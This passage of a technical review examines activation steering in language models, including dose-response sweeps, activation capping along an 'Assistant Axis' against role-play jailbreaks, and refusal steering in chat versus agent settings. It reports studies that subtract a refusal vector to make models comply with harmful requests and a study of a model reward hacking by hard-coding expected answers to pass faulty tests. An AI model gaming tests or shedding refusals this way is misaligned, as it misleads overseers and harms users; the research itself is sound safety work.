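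If the gains are real, a plausible cause is overlap between the concept and the task. The concepts include mathematics and code, which also come up in MMLU, so steering towards a mathematical concept might help with mathematical questions. Twenty questions are too few to check this for a single concept, because the standard error is about 11 points. Pooling the questions by subject would show whether the gains are concentrated where concept and subject match. Alternatively, steering might weaken a tendency to choose one answer letter too often. That effect would also reverse with the sign, but it would be unrelated to the concept's meaning.

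Yu and colleagues' MMLU results provide a second check. They cover 11 models, each tested on 2,000 questions at doses up to ±0.40. At a dose of +0.10, accuracy rose in five models, fell in four and stayed the same in two, which is about what chance would predict. The largest gain was 0.60 percentage points, or 12 questions, in the version of Qwen2.5 7B without chat training. If steering had changed whether 60 answers were right, a net change of at least 12 would occur by chance about one time in six.

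The full sweep for that model is still shaped like a hormetic curve on the positive side. The last column is calculated from a simple formula in the dose ρ, with constants fitted to the data.

| Dose ρ | Change in accuracy (points) | 5ρ − 21ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −5.20 | −5.36 |
| −0.30 | −3.45 | −3.39 |
| −0.20 | −2.15 | −1.84 |
| −0.10 | −0.95 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.29 |
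| +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| +0.30 | −0.60 | −0.39 |
| +0.40 | −1.30 | −1.36 |

The formula combines a directional effect, 5ρ, with a harm that grows with the square of the dose whatever its sign, and it comes within about a third of a point of every measurement. At small positive doses, the directional effect is larger than the harm, but at larger ones the harm exceeds it. At negative doses, both lower the score. A smooth curve through zero can therefore produce a small gain that disappears when the sign is reversed, with no special mechanism at low doses. This requires only that the unsteered model isn't quite at its best along this direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming perfect training.

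The same results suggest that suppression may reduce ability more than amplification does. In 9 of the 11 models, accuracy was lower at −0.40 than at +0.40. The evidence is weak, because the difference was under one point in six of those nine models and all the models answered the same questions. The pattern also conflicts with the persona experiments of Izawa and colleagues, in which amplification damaged coherence sooner than suppression did.

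### Degenerate and off-topic answers

Researchers can keep breakdown from distorting a trait score by reporting failed answers separately. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) did this for refusal in two 8-billion-parameter models, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1. They subtracted a refusal vector to make the models comply with harmful requests and added it to make them refuse harmless ones. They scaled every vector to length one and tested whole-number doses up to 12 for harmful requests and up to 8 for harmless ones.

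Bodin and colleagues counted a prompt as flipped if at least one dose produced the intended response in text that was not degenerate. They separately recorded the share of prompts that degenerated at some dose, and the median across prompts of the lowest dose that flipped each one. Their steerability score is the share of prompts flipped in each direction, averaged over the two directions. In Tülu, it ranged from 0.730 to 0.990, depending on the dataset used to build the vector.

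The flipped share can't fall as the range of doses grows, because a prompt that flips at dose 4 and degenerates at dose 7 still counts as flipped. Suppose 30 of 90 prompts flip only at doses 3 and 4, another 30 only at 5 and 6, and the last 30 only at 7 and 8, and that each prompt degenerates at higher doses. The flipped share is then 100%, but an ordinary dose-response curve would stay at 33% from dose 3 to dose 8 and then drop to zero. The flipped share is useful to someone who can adjust the dose for each prompt, but someone who has to fix one dose in advance needs the curve.

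Testing many doses also gives each prompt more chances to flip by accident. If unrelated variation produced the intended response 5% of the time, independently at each dose, 46% of prompts would flip at least once across 12 doses. Testing random vectors at the same doses would show how much of a score comes from these accidental flips. Averaging over the two directions also hides asymmetry, since a score of 0.73 could mean 73% in both directions or 100% in one and 46% in the other.

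Reporting degenerate text doesn't catch every failed answer, because a steered model can write fluently about the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues scored fluency and relevance separately, each from 0 to 2. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the trained steering method ReFT-r1 raised concept expression by 1.24 points at its selected dose. Fluency fell by only 0.22 but relevance to the instruction fell by 0.91, so a researcher who checked only fluency would have missed most of the damage.

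Off-topic answers can score high on some traits and low on others. If the trait is mentioning a concept, an answer that ignores the question can still get the top score. The judge in Yang and colleagues' suite, for example, checks for the concept regardless of grammar or coherence. If the trait is complying with a harmful request, an off-topic answer is scored as not showing the trait. The same vector could therefore appear to keep working at high doses on the first kind of trait and to reverse on the second, even though its effect on the model is the same in both cases.

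A useful dose table would therefore sort every output into one of four groups: on topic with the trait, on topic without it, fluent but off topic, and degenerate. If the trait falls because more outputs are on topic without it, the model has changed its behaviour. If more outputs are off topic or degenerate instead, the fall is weak evidence about the trait.

### Breakdown or reversal

By this standard, the number of misaligned answers from Qwen3.5-27B collapsed mainly because the model broke down and gave too few usable answers for the count to stay high. Breakdown is also the most likely cause of the falls across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, but separate averages aren't enough to prove it.

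None of these sweeps demonstrates a real reversal of the target trait. The closest case is at strength 5, where none of the four coherent answers was misaligned, but counting only coherent answers could explain that equally well. A convincing reversal would require the trait to decline while most answers remain coherent and on topic. The score would also have to cover the whole concept, since the probability of a single word can rise and then fall while the concept as a whole keeps becoming more likely.

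## Keeping activations inside their normal range

In most of these sweeps, the text broke down under strong steering before the behaviour could reverse. If this breakdown begins when activations leave their natural range in either direction, keeping them inside the range could prevent most of it. Earlier results are mixed. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of competence on both sides of zero to activations leaving their usual region, but Claude 3 Sonnet's multiple-choice accuracy held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5, which apparently extend well beyond the features' natural range. Several studies from 2026 address the idea more directly by restricting where steering can move an activation or measuring how far it moves.

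### An axis from role-play to the Assistant

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make them play another character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that separates these two states in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and combined five instructions for each role with 240 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged how fully the chat model played the role in each answer. If the chat model fully played a role in at least ten answers, the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a role vector.

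The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average of the role vectors. High projections onto the axis are associated with assistant-like answers, and low projections with role-play.

Lu and colleagues first added the axis with a constant coefficient. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a harmful character. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly, while steering away raised it only slightly and made the text worse at high strengths. The starting rates were already high, which may explain why steering away changed them less.

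In a second study, the rate of harmful responses had more room to move in both directions. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, steered Qwen3-32B on jailbreaks in nine languages. The model gave harmful help 51.1% of the time without steering, 22.9% at a coefficient of +0.75 (towards the Assistant) and 57.7% at −0.50. The log-odds fell by about 1.7 per unit of coefficient on the positive side and rose by about 0.5 per unit on the negative side, so the starting rate can't explain the difference. Incoherent answers might explain it, because the judge counted only clear and useful help as harmful. They would exaggerate the fall under positive steering and hide part of the rise under negative steering.

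### Capping one token at a time

Activation capping replaces the constant push with a rule that acts only on tokens below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. Suppose τ is 4. On a token with a projection of 6, h·v − τ is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and the activation stays as it was. On a token with a projection of 1, the difference is −3, so the rule adds 3v and the projection becomes 4.

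| Intervention | Token at 6 | Token at 1 | Token at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Cap with τ = 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Add +3 | 9 | 4 | 15 |

Both interventions bring the second token to 4, but constant addition also moves the tokens that needed no correction. If the natural range ended at 8, constant addition would push the first token out of it.

Despite its name, the cap is a floor. It limits movement only toward role-playing, so the token at 12 stays at 12 even if ordinary text never produces that value. Replacing min with max gives a ceiling, and keeping an activation inside a range would take both. Like the one-sided clamp in *AxBench*, the floor can only raise the projection, so it amplifies the Assistant direction with a dose that depends on the token.

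### Where the threshold lies

Lu and colleagues chose τ by computing the projections of 912,000 answers, which the model gave either as itself or while playing other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as values of τ. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities, and it was close to the Assistant's average projection.

This threshold is at the average, not the outer edge of the range. If the projections of ordinary Assistant answers are spread evenly around their average, a floor there changes about half of those answers, though many only slightly. A floor at the 1st percentile, which is much closer to the edge, worked less well. The results therefore support pulling activations back to a typical level, but they don't show that problems start at the edge of the range.

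The position of the Assistant's average is also puzzling. Role-play should project lower than the Assistant, so in a set with so much role-play, the Assistant's average should lie well above the 25th percentile. The researchers may have counted percentiles from the Assistant's end of the axis. If so, the floor would raise about three quarters of the answers in the set.

Capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once. Lu and colleagues report capping results for two models. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

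### Harmful answers and abilities

At these settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Anthropic's announcement of the research gives roughly 50%, but the paper's figure is better to use because it comes with the settings that produced it. The reduction is relative, so a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still do so about 32% of the time. Without a jailbreak, the same questions produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

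Capping did not lower scores on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised a few scores slightly. However, the researchers used these same tests to pick the best settings from many combinations of layers and thresholds, which tends to make the chosen settings look better than they are. None of the benchmarks measures creative writing or acting, which a floor meant to limit role-play seems most likely to harm.

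The best threshold also differed between similar directions. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the direction along which the role vectors vary most, which has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer. Capping along this direction reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis. In Qwen, a floor at the 1st percentile worked better than one at the 25th, which had been the strictest effective floor for the Assistant Axis.

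### Capping compared with constant steering

According to Anthropic, constant steering risks hurting a model's capabilities, while capping preserves them and is about as effective against jailbreaks. The benchmark results above are for capping alone, so they don't test how it compares with constant steering.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared adding a steering vector with capping activations. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing in the expected answers. To reduce this reward hacking, they built a difference-of-means direction for it and either added a negative multiple of the direction to the activations or capped the activations' projection onto it. They also tested the model's ability on the original problems, which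 had correct tests. Each rate comes from 60 runs.

| Intervention | Reward hacking | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Add −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Add −6 | 0% | 77% |
| Add −8 | 0% | 70% |

Constant addition removed the cheating at least as well as capping, with no clear loss of ability. The 90% intervals for the last column extend about 10 points either way, so a small loss could have gone undetected. Floors did worse than addition. When the researchers steered towards reasoning that cites a written rule against reward hacking, the strictest floor left a hacking rate of 10%, while adding 8 on every token left 3%. There is little evidence that constant steering does more harm than capping, though capping may still be safer over long conversations or at higher doses.

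Meek and colleagues also measured each push against the natural spread of activations. A push of size c along a direction v counts as

|c| · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's unsteered activations. This scale accounts for the fact that components vary together. Suppose two components each have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9. A push of 4 along the first looks like 2 standard deviations. But given the value of the second component, the first normally varies by only 0.87, so the push really amounts to 4.6. An activation can thus look ordinary on each component and still be a combination that the model almost never produces.

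### Weekdays on a loop

The same problem is clearer for concepts whose activations lie along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the residual stream at layer 28 and averaged the activations for each answer. The averages for the seven days form a loop in calendar order, as do those for the twelve months. The averages for letters and ages form open curves.

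If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a straight push halfway from Monday to Thursday ends only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest day is 0.81 away and the farthest 1.22, while neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so this midpoint isn't really close to any day. Its projection onto the Monday-to-Thursday direction is still exactly halfway between two natural values, so a cap along that direction would not change it.

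Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a straight line with what they call manifold steering, which follows a smooth curve through the averages. At each of 50 points on a path, they replaced the model's activation and recorded the next-token probabilities. Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any weekday.

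To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers fitted another curve through the model's unsteered output probabilities. They then calculated the distance from each steered output p to the nearest point q on that curve:

D = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

D is 0 when the two distributions match. It is 0.35 when half of the probability has moved to words that q rules out. These are the sums of D over the 50 points, averaged over many pairs of start and end values:

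| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight path scores about 2.8 times as high on average, but the damage varies by concept. If half of the probability at three points had gone to other words, those points alone would contribute more than the weekday total of 0.93, so most of the straight path for weekdays must have stayed close to natural outputs. For ages, it would take about 39 such points out of 50 to reach the total.

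The comparison is flawed because the two methods replaced different amounts of the activation. Manifold steering changed only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering overwrote everything. Some of the straight path's disadvantage may come from losing the information outside those 64 components.

A test in the opposite direction avoids part of this problem. The researchers started from straight lines and optimised the activations until the outputs moved naturally from one answer to the next. The optimised paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the optimised path, compared with 42% for a straight line. The match was much looser for ages, where the figures were 47% and 24%.

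Curvature predicts how the damage should grow with the dose. A push of length s along the tangent of a circle with radius r takes the activation off the circle by

√(r² + s²) − r ≈ s²/2r

when s is small. Reversing the push makes no difference, and doubling it quadruples the departure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory gives the same square law for prediction loss near zero. Here, though, the symmetry depends on the circle. Near the end of an open curve, such as the one for ages, a push in one direction runs out of natural values much sooner than a push in the other.

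Weekdays have a known order and one-word answers. Nobody knows yet whether refusal or sycophancy also lies on a curve like this, or how a researcher would find such a curve without knowing the order in advance.

### Angle and length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated steering's effect on an activation's angle from its effect on the activation's length, or norm. They steered seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, towards truthfulness, non-toxicity and positive sentiment. They measured the angle between an activation and the concept's direction by its cosine, which is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

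The same coefficient can have very different effects on the two quantities. Take two activations with a cosine of 0.1 and norms of 10 and 40, and add 10 units of the concept's direction to each. The cosine of the shorter one rises to 0.74 and its norm grows by 48%. The longer one reaches a cosine of only 0.33, and its norm grows by 5%. To bring an activation of norm r from a cosine of c to a target γ, the coefficient has to be

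α = r · (γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

For a target of 0.7, this gives 8.8 for the shorter activation and 35 for the longer one. In both cases the norm grows by 39%, a factor of √((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²)). At a target of 0.3, it would grow by only 4%.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations to find out whether their direction or their norm carries the concept. On one sentiment dataset, a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 92.5% of the time with the full activations, 92.4% with all norms set to one, which leaves only the direction, and 53.4% with the norm alone. The pattern was the same for the other models and datasets.

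The norm still affected how much steering damaged the model. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to a target cosine, then either kept its original norm or multiplied it by a constant. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The perplexities below are multiples of the unsteered model's, and the task scores are changes in percentage points.

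| Target cosine | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Task score, norm kept | Task score, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activations nearly halved perplexity and barely changed the task score, but perplexity was still 83.5 times its normal level, so the model remained badly broken. The angle matters much more than the length. With the norm kept, raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 improved the task score by less than one point and multiplied perplexity by almost five. At 0.7 the task score fell too, which is another case where a rise and fall in the score coincides with the model breaking down.

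The researchers suggest that a longer vector has more capacity, so it can hold the steered concept without displacing the context. Normalisation offers another possible explanation. It makes later layers respond to a longer vector much as they do to a shorter one with the same direction. But these layers add their output to the unnormalised vector, and the same output changes a longer vector's direction less. If the later layers respond badly to the unusual angle, extra length would reduce the effect of that response.

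Neither explanation fits another of the paper's results. Restoring the original norms after adding the same vector to every token made little difference, although this also changes only the length of the activations, not their angle. The first token of the prompt may explain the difference, because its norm is unusually large in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a constant vector hardly turns its activation, but steering to a fixed target cosine turns it as far as any other token's. Exempting the first token from steering would test this.

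All the targets were positive, so these experiments did not test suppression. Comparing the targets with the cosines that ordinary text produces would show whether perplexity starts to rise sharply at the edge of the natural range.

### Which text sets the range

An activation limit depends on the text used to measure it. Lu and colleagues measured theirs in English, and Yoo and colleagues checked whether it suits 30 other languages in the same Qwen model. They compared the average activation of ordinary, unprompted Assistant answers in each language with the English threshold, and only the English average was above it. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter typical answers in all 30 other languages, and it would generally change activations most in languages with little text on the web.

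The direction of the axis also changes with language. When Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each language, the cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Noise explains only part of the difference, since two independently built Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.89 with each other. The effect on behaviour was smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The researchers didn't test the cap itself in other languages, so its side effects there are unknown.

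The normal range also depends on subject matter. Meek and colleagues had to choose new thresholds when they moved from programming to ordinary questions, because the activations were distributed differently. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of the activation norm was 17% of its average on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers. A single limit for all text would be too loose for the biomedical questions and would constantly interfere with activations on the scientific papers.

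### Normal values in the wrong context

A value that is common in ordinary text can still be wrong for the text at hand. Lu and colleagues had models play a role and then asked them a harmful question. The models rarely gave harmful answers when their projections were near the Assistant's end, but lower projections did not reliably predict harmful answers. For example, the *angel* and *demon* roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. A floor on the projection would treat both roles alike. It would also raise projections when a user asks for a particular authorial voice, because such requests lower them as some harmful conversations do.

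Setting the dose by context is one way around this. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to tell text with the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, from neutral text. For each token, the classifier outputs a number g between 0 and 1, and the method blends the original activation with the steered one:

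h ← (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

where T is any steering method. If T adds 10v, the token moves by 0.5 when g is 0.05 and by 9 when g is 0.9. A cap looks only at the component that it changes, whereas this classifier can use information from the whole activation. It could in principle separate the angel from the demon if it had examples of both.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their method reduces toxicity more than uniform steering does for the same loss of ability, and that it outperforms three other methods that adapt to the input. The neutral examples were essential. When the researchers trained the classifier and the steering together without penalising changes to neutral text, g rose to nearly 1 for every token, which made the steering uniform again. The dose therefore depends on a choice of reference text here too. A classifier trained without harmless fiction about demons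 may well flag such fiction for correction.

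## The same steering vector in chat and in an agent

An activation's normal range depends on language and subject matter, so it may also change when a chat model works as an agent, carrying out a task over several turns with tools such as web search. Researchers usually choose steering coefficients in single-turn chat, even for models that will run as agents. Pinto tested whether a coefficient has the same effect in both settings by applying the same vectors at a range of coefficients in each, then fitting a four-parameter curve to each sweep.

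### Refusal in two settings

Pinto steered six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters along a refusal direction taken from chat prompts. Five experiments, which Pinto calls the induce arm, used this direction to make a model refuse more often, and three used it to make one refuse less often.

In the chat setting, the model received a request and answered it once. In the agent setting, it received the same request inside a ReAct prompt, a common format in which the model writes a thought, chooses an action, reads the result and repeats. The dummy tools always returned the same results. Each experiment used about 200 requests, and Pinto discarded incoherent outputs before fitting the curves. At least five random vectors of the same length served as controls.

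These are the results for raising refusal in the four models that passed Pinto's validity check. The intervals are for the shift between the two midpoints, because the paper gives none for the midpoints themselves.

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Shift (95% interval) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (+0.78 to +1.27) | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | −0.47 |
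| Gemma-3-12B | 2320 | 1434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | −0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to +0.8) | −0.01 |

Llama needed a larger dose as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed smaller ones. The smaller Qwen model showed no clear shift. The two models that passed the check for lowering refusal, Qwen2.5-7B (log ratio −1.01) and OLMo-2-7B (−0.37), also needed a smaller dose as agents than in chat.

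The raw shifts can't be compared across models because each model has its own dose scale. Gemma's sweep went up to a coefficient of 4096, while the highest doses for the other models were between 13 and 77. The log ratio,

Λ = ln(agent midpoint / chat midpoint),

removes the units. Halving the length of a steering vector would double both midpoints and leave Λ unchanged. Taking the logarithm also makes opposite changes equal in size, so a doubled midpoint gives +0.69 and a halved one gives −0.69. Gemma's raw shift is 72 times as large as Qwen2.5-7B's, but in both models the agent reached its midpoint at 62% to 63% of the chat dose. Llama's agent needed 121%.

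### Ratios at a single dose

The first version of Pinto's study, from July 2026, described each model by its gain, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. Pinto measured the gain at one dose or averaged it over a narrow range of doses. It ranged from 0.43 to 2.00 across models, so some models seemed to amplify steering in the agent and others seemed to weaken it.

This classification depends on the dose. Over the full sweeps, Llama's gain went from 0.07 to 1.11, and Qwen2.5-7B's gain for raising refusal went from 10.05 to 0.84. Pinto calculated gains for five combinations of model and arm, and all five were above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others.

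A shift in the midpoint alone can cause most of this variation if the curves are steep. Suppose both settings follow Hill curves with Llama's two midpoints, the same maximum and an invented steepness of 14.

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 61% | 10% | 0.16 |
| 6 | 95% | 59% | 0.61 |
| 9 | 100% | 99.8% | 1.00 |

A researcher who tested only dose 4 would conclude that the vector hardly works in an agent, while one who tested only dose 9 would find no difference between chat and agent. The gain in this example never exceeds 1, but Llama's measured gain is 1.11 (interval 1.06 to 1.17), so the real curves must also differ in something besides their midpoints.

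Opposite shifts in midpoint can also produce nearly the same gain. The agent setting raised Llama's midpoint and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's, yet Llama's gain was 1.00 at dose 9 and Qwen's was 1.04 at dose 53, with overlapping intervals. Pinto compared 80 pairs of results with opposite shifts and found overlapping intervals in only nine.

Comparing drugs at a single dose can mislead in the same way. In a hypothetical example from *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*, one drug looks stronger at low concentrations and another at high ones.

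### Moving a usable window from chat to an agent

A dose that has a mild effect in chat can have an extreme one in an agent. In the July version, Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B towards refusal on 159 requests that the unsteered model never refused in either setting. At a coefficient of 24, it refused 25% of them in chat and 92.5% as an agent. A developer who chose this dose in chat to make the model a little more cautious would have deployed an agent that refused almost all of these requests. In Llama, by contrast, a dose that raised refusals by 22 percentage points in chat raised them by only about 1 point in the agent.

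Multiplying a chat window by the ratio of midpoints doesn't reliably give the agent's window, because the upper limit depends on the breakdown curve, not the trait curve. Suppose the usable window from 4 to 5.8 in the earlier invented example was for chat. If the dose needed for the trait is 21% higher in the agent, as Llama's midpoint was, the lower limit rises to 4.8. If breakdown begins at the same dose as in chat, the window runs from 4.8 to 5.8. If breakdown begins at a dose 20% lower, the upper limit falls to 4.6 and no usable dose remains. A developer therefore has to measure both the trait and the breakdown in the agent.

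Agents can also fail in ways that chat models can't, because they have to write tool calls in a fixed format. Pinto found that steered agents followed the format less well as the dose increased. The study's validity check doesn't detect these format errors, so the results at the highest doses are the least trustworthy in each agent sweep.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a dose-response curve with a dip that may have a similar cause. Yap ran an agent through 50 scenarios without steering and under 35 steering conditions, 1,800 runs in total. One vector was supposed to make the agent more eager to use tools. Without steering, the agent made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios. At a multiplier of 2, that share rose to 58%, the opposite of the intended effect, but at 3 it fell to 26%. The agent averaged 1.34 calls without steering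 and 4.26 at a multiplier of 3, where 88% of the calls were web searches.

Yap calls this a phase transition and describes the model as passing through unstable formatting before reaching a new mode of behaviour. If badly formatted calls counted as no call, the dip at 2 could come from formatting failures rather than fewer attempts to call tools. Counting attempted and valid tool calls separately would distinguish the two. Yap didn't run a matching sweep in chat, so the results don't show whether the dip is specific to agents.

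### A shift produced by broken text

The largest positive shift in Pinto's data was for OLMo-2-7B, in the experiment on raising refusal. The fitted midpoint was 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent, a shift of +20.4. The estimate looked precise, with an interval of +18.9 to +21.8.

The fit does not match the observed responses. In the agent, the response, measured relative to the unsteered model, rose to 0.995 at dose 30 and dropped to −0.005 at dose 43. Only 23% of the agent's outputs were still coherent at dose 30, and only 2 of about 200 were coherent at dose 43. A four-parameter curve can only rise or only fall, and the fitted curve fell, with its midpoint between doses 30 and 43, where the model was breaking down. Calculating the shift from the doses at which the observed responses crossed 0.5 gives −3.6 instead, which would mean that the agent needed a smaller dose than the chat model.

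The program's weighting made the problem worse. It gives more weight to doses with more certain measurements, but it couldn't calculate an uncertainty from the two coherent outputs at dose 43. So it used the smallest uncertainty it allows, which gave those two outputs as much weight as the most reliable measurements in the sweep. In chat, no outputs were coherent at dose 43, so that dose dropped out and the two curves covered different dose ranges.

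The interval was narrow because it reflects only how much the fitted midpoint changes when the program resamples the requests, and doesn't account for a curve of the wrong shape. Pinto excluded this experiment and treats the shift as unknown, without adopting −3.6 as a corrected value. Including the experiment would have given the study a second model with a positive shift.

The rule that excluded it compares the steering vector with random vectors. The ceiling is the dose at which the steering vector no longer separates the chat and agent responses more than random vectors do, and the rule accepts an experiment only if both midpoints are below that ceiling. Starling-7B also failed this check, in an experiment on lowering refusal. Passing isn't always strong evidence of a valid fit, because in three of the six accepted experiments the sweep never reached a ceiling, which left no measured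 limit to compare the midpoints with.

### Explanations for the shift

Pinto tested three simpler explanations for the shifts and rejected all of them:

- **Larger activations.** If a long agent prompt changes the size of the residual stream, the same push becomes a different fraction of it. This should move the midpoint in the same direction in every model, but Llama's moved up and several others moved down.
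- **A head start.** The agent prompt may already move activations towards refusal or away from it before steering begins. Pinto measured this alignment and calculated the shifts it would cause, but they didn't match the observed ones.
- **Unequal delivery.** The same coefficient may move activations further in one setting than in the other. Pinto measured the movement in three experiments on two models and converted the doses accordingly. No shift changed sign.

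The case against the first explanation depends partly on Llama, the only accepted model with a positive shift. But the sizes of the predicted shifts were also wrong.

In three model families, Pinto measured how much of the added direction remained at the last layer, and found 0.83 to 1.16 times as much in the agent as in chat. The steering vector therefore isn't simply lost in the longer prompt. The difference between the two settings seems to lie in how the model turns that direction into behaviour.

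In the July version, Pinto added the components of the agent prompt to Qwen2.5-7B's chat prompt one at a time to find which one changed the gain. The thought–action–observation format accounted for essentially all of the increase. Describing the model's role, listing the tools and running a real loop with tool results had no clear effect. The format was also the decisive step in Gemma-2-9B, where the gain rose, and in Yi-1.5-9B, where it fell. These tests suggest that the format is the source of the change, but they used gains at single doses, so they don't show whether it changes the midpoint, the maximum or both.

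Nobody can yet predict the shift for a new model. Pinto tried to predict it from how strongly the steering direction affects a model's next-token probabilities before the model writes any text. This measure accounted for 99.9% of the variation when Pinto predicted each of four existing cases from the other three. But that result depended on one way of calculating the measure, and every version that Pinto considers defensible did worse than guessing the average. Pinto then recorded a prediction for Gemma-3-12B before running the sweep on that model, and the prediction failed both tests set in advance. An earlier predictor, based on how much the agent prompt changes a model's refusal rate without steering, had already failed on Yi.

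### How firm the shifts are

The study has one independent author, who had an autonomous research loop run the experiments, and no other group has repeated it. Three models provide evidence that an agent setting can reduce the dose a vector needs, but only Llama provides evidence that it can increase the dose. When Pinto refitted Llama's curves without the doses above the validity ceiling, the shift stayed positive, but its interval widened to between −0.03 and +1.59, which includes zero. In the July result, the same model barely responded as an agent to a dose that worked in chat. This supports a positive shift, although the result comes from the same author and similar methods.

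Besides the difference in format, the chat prompt includes an instruction that encourages compliance, and the agent prompt doesn't. Removing this instruction could make refusal easier to induce, which would lower the agent's midpoint even if the ReAct format had no effect. In the July test, the step that removed the instruction had no clear effect on the gain, but Pinto ran that test at only one dose in one model.

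The log ratio has a more basic limitation, which pharmacologists know from comparing drugs. The potency ratio of two drugs is the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* (Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues, 2019) explains that this ratio is the same at every level of effect only if stretching the dose axis turns one drug's dose-response curve exactly into the other's. For Hill curves with the same baseline, this requires equal maximum effects and equal steepness.

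Laboratories check that a sample's dose-response curve has the same shape as the standard's before they report a potency. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, which sets a reference for a cancer drug, the analysts fitted four-parameter curves to each sample and to the standard, and estimated a relative potency only after showing that the two curves had equivalent limits and steepness.

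Pinto's curves only partly meet this standard. Their fitted upper limits agree to within 0.013, but in three of the five experiments tested, the distance between the chat and agent curves changes with the level of response. Pinto therefore doesn't describe either curve as a shifted copy of the other. However, the test was for a constant distance in coefficient units, not a constant ratio. If the agent always needed 1.21 times the chat dose, the distance would grow with the dose.

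Llama's distance shrinks instead, from 1.25 at 10% of the response to 0.78 at 90%. The chat dose must be below the midpoint of 4.84 at the 10% level and above it at the 90% level, so the ratio of doses falls from more than 1.26 to less than 1.16. The log ratio of +0.19 therefore describes only the middle of the curve, though the shift is positive at all five levels Pinto tested. The intervals at 10% and 90% overlap, so the ratio may change less than these estimates suggest.

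### Raising and lowering refusal

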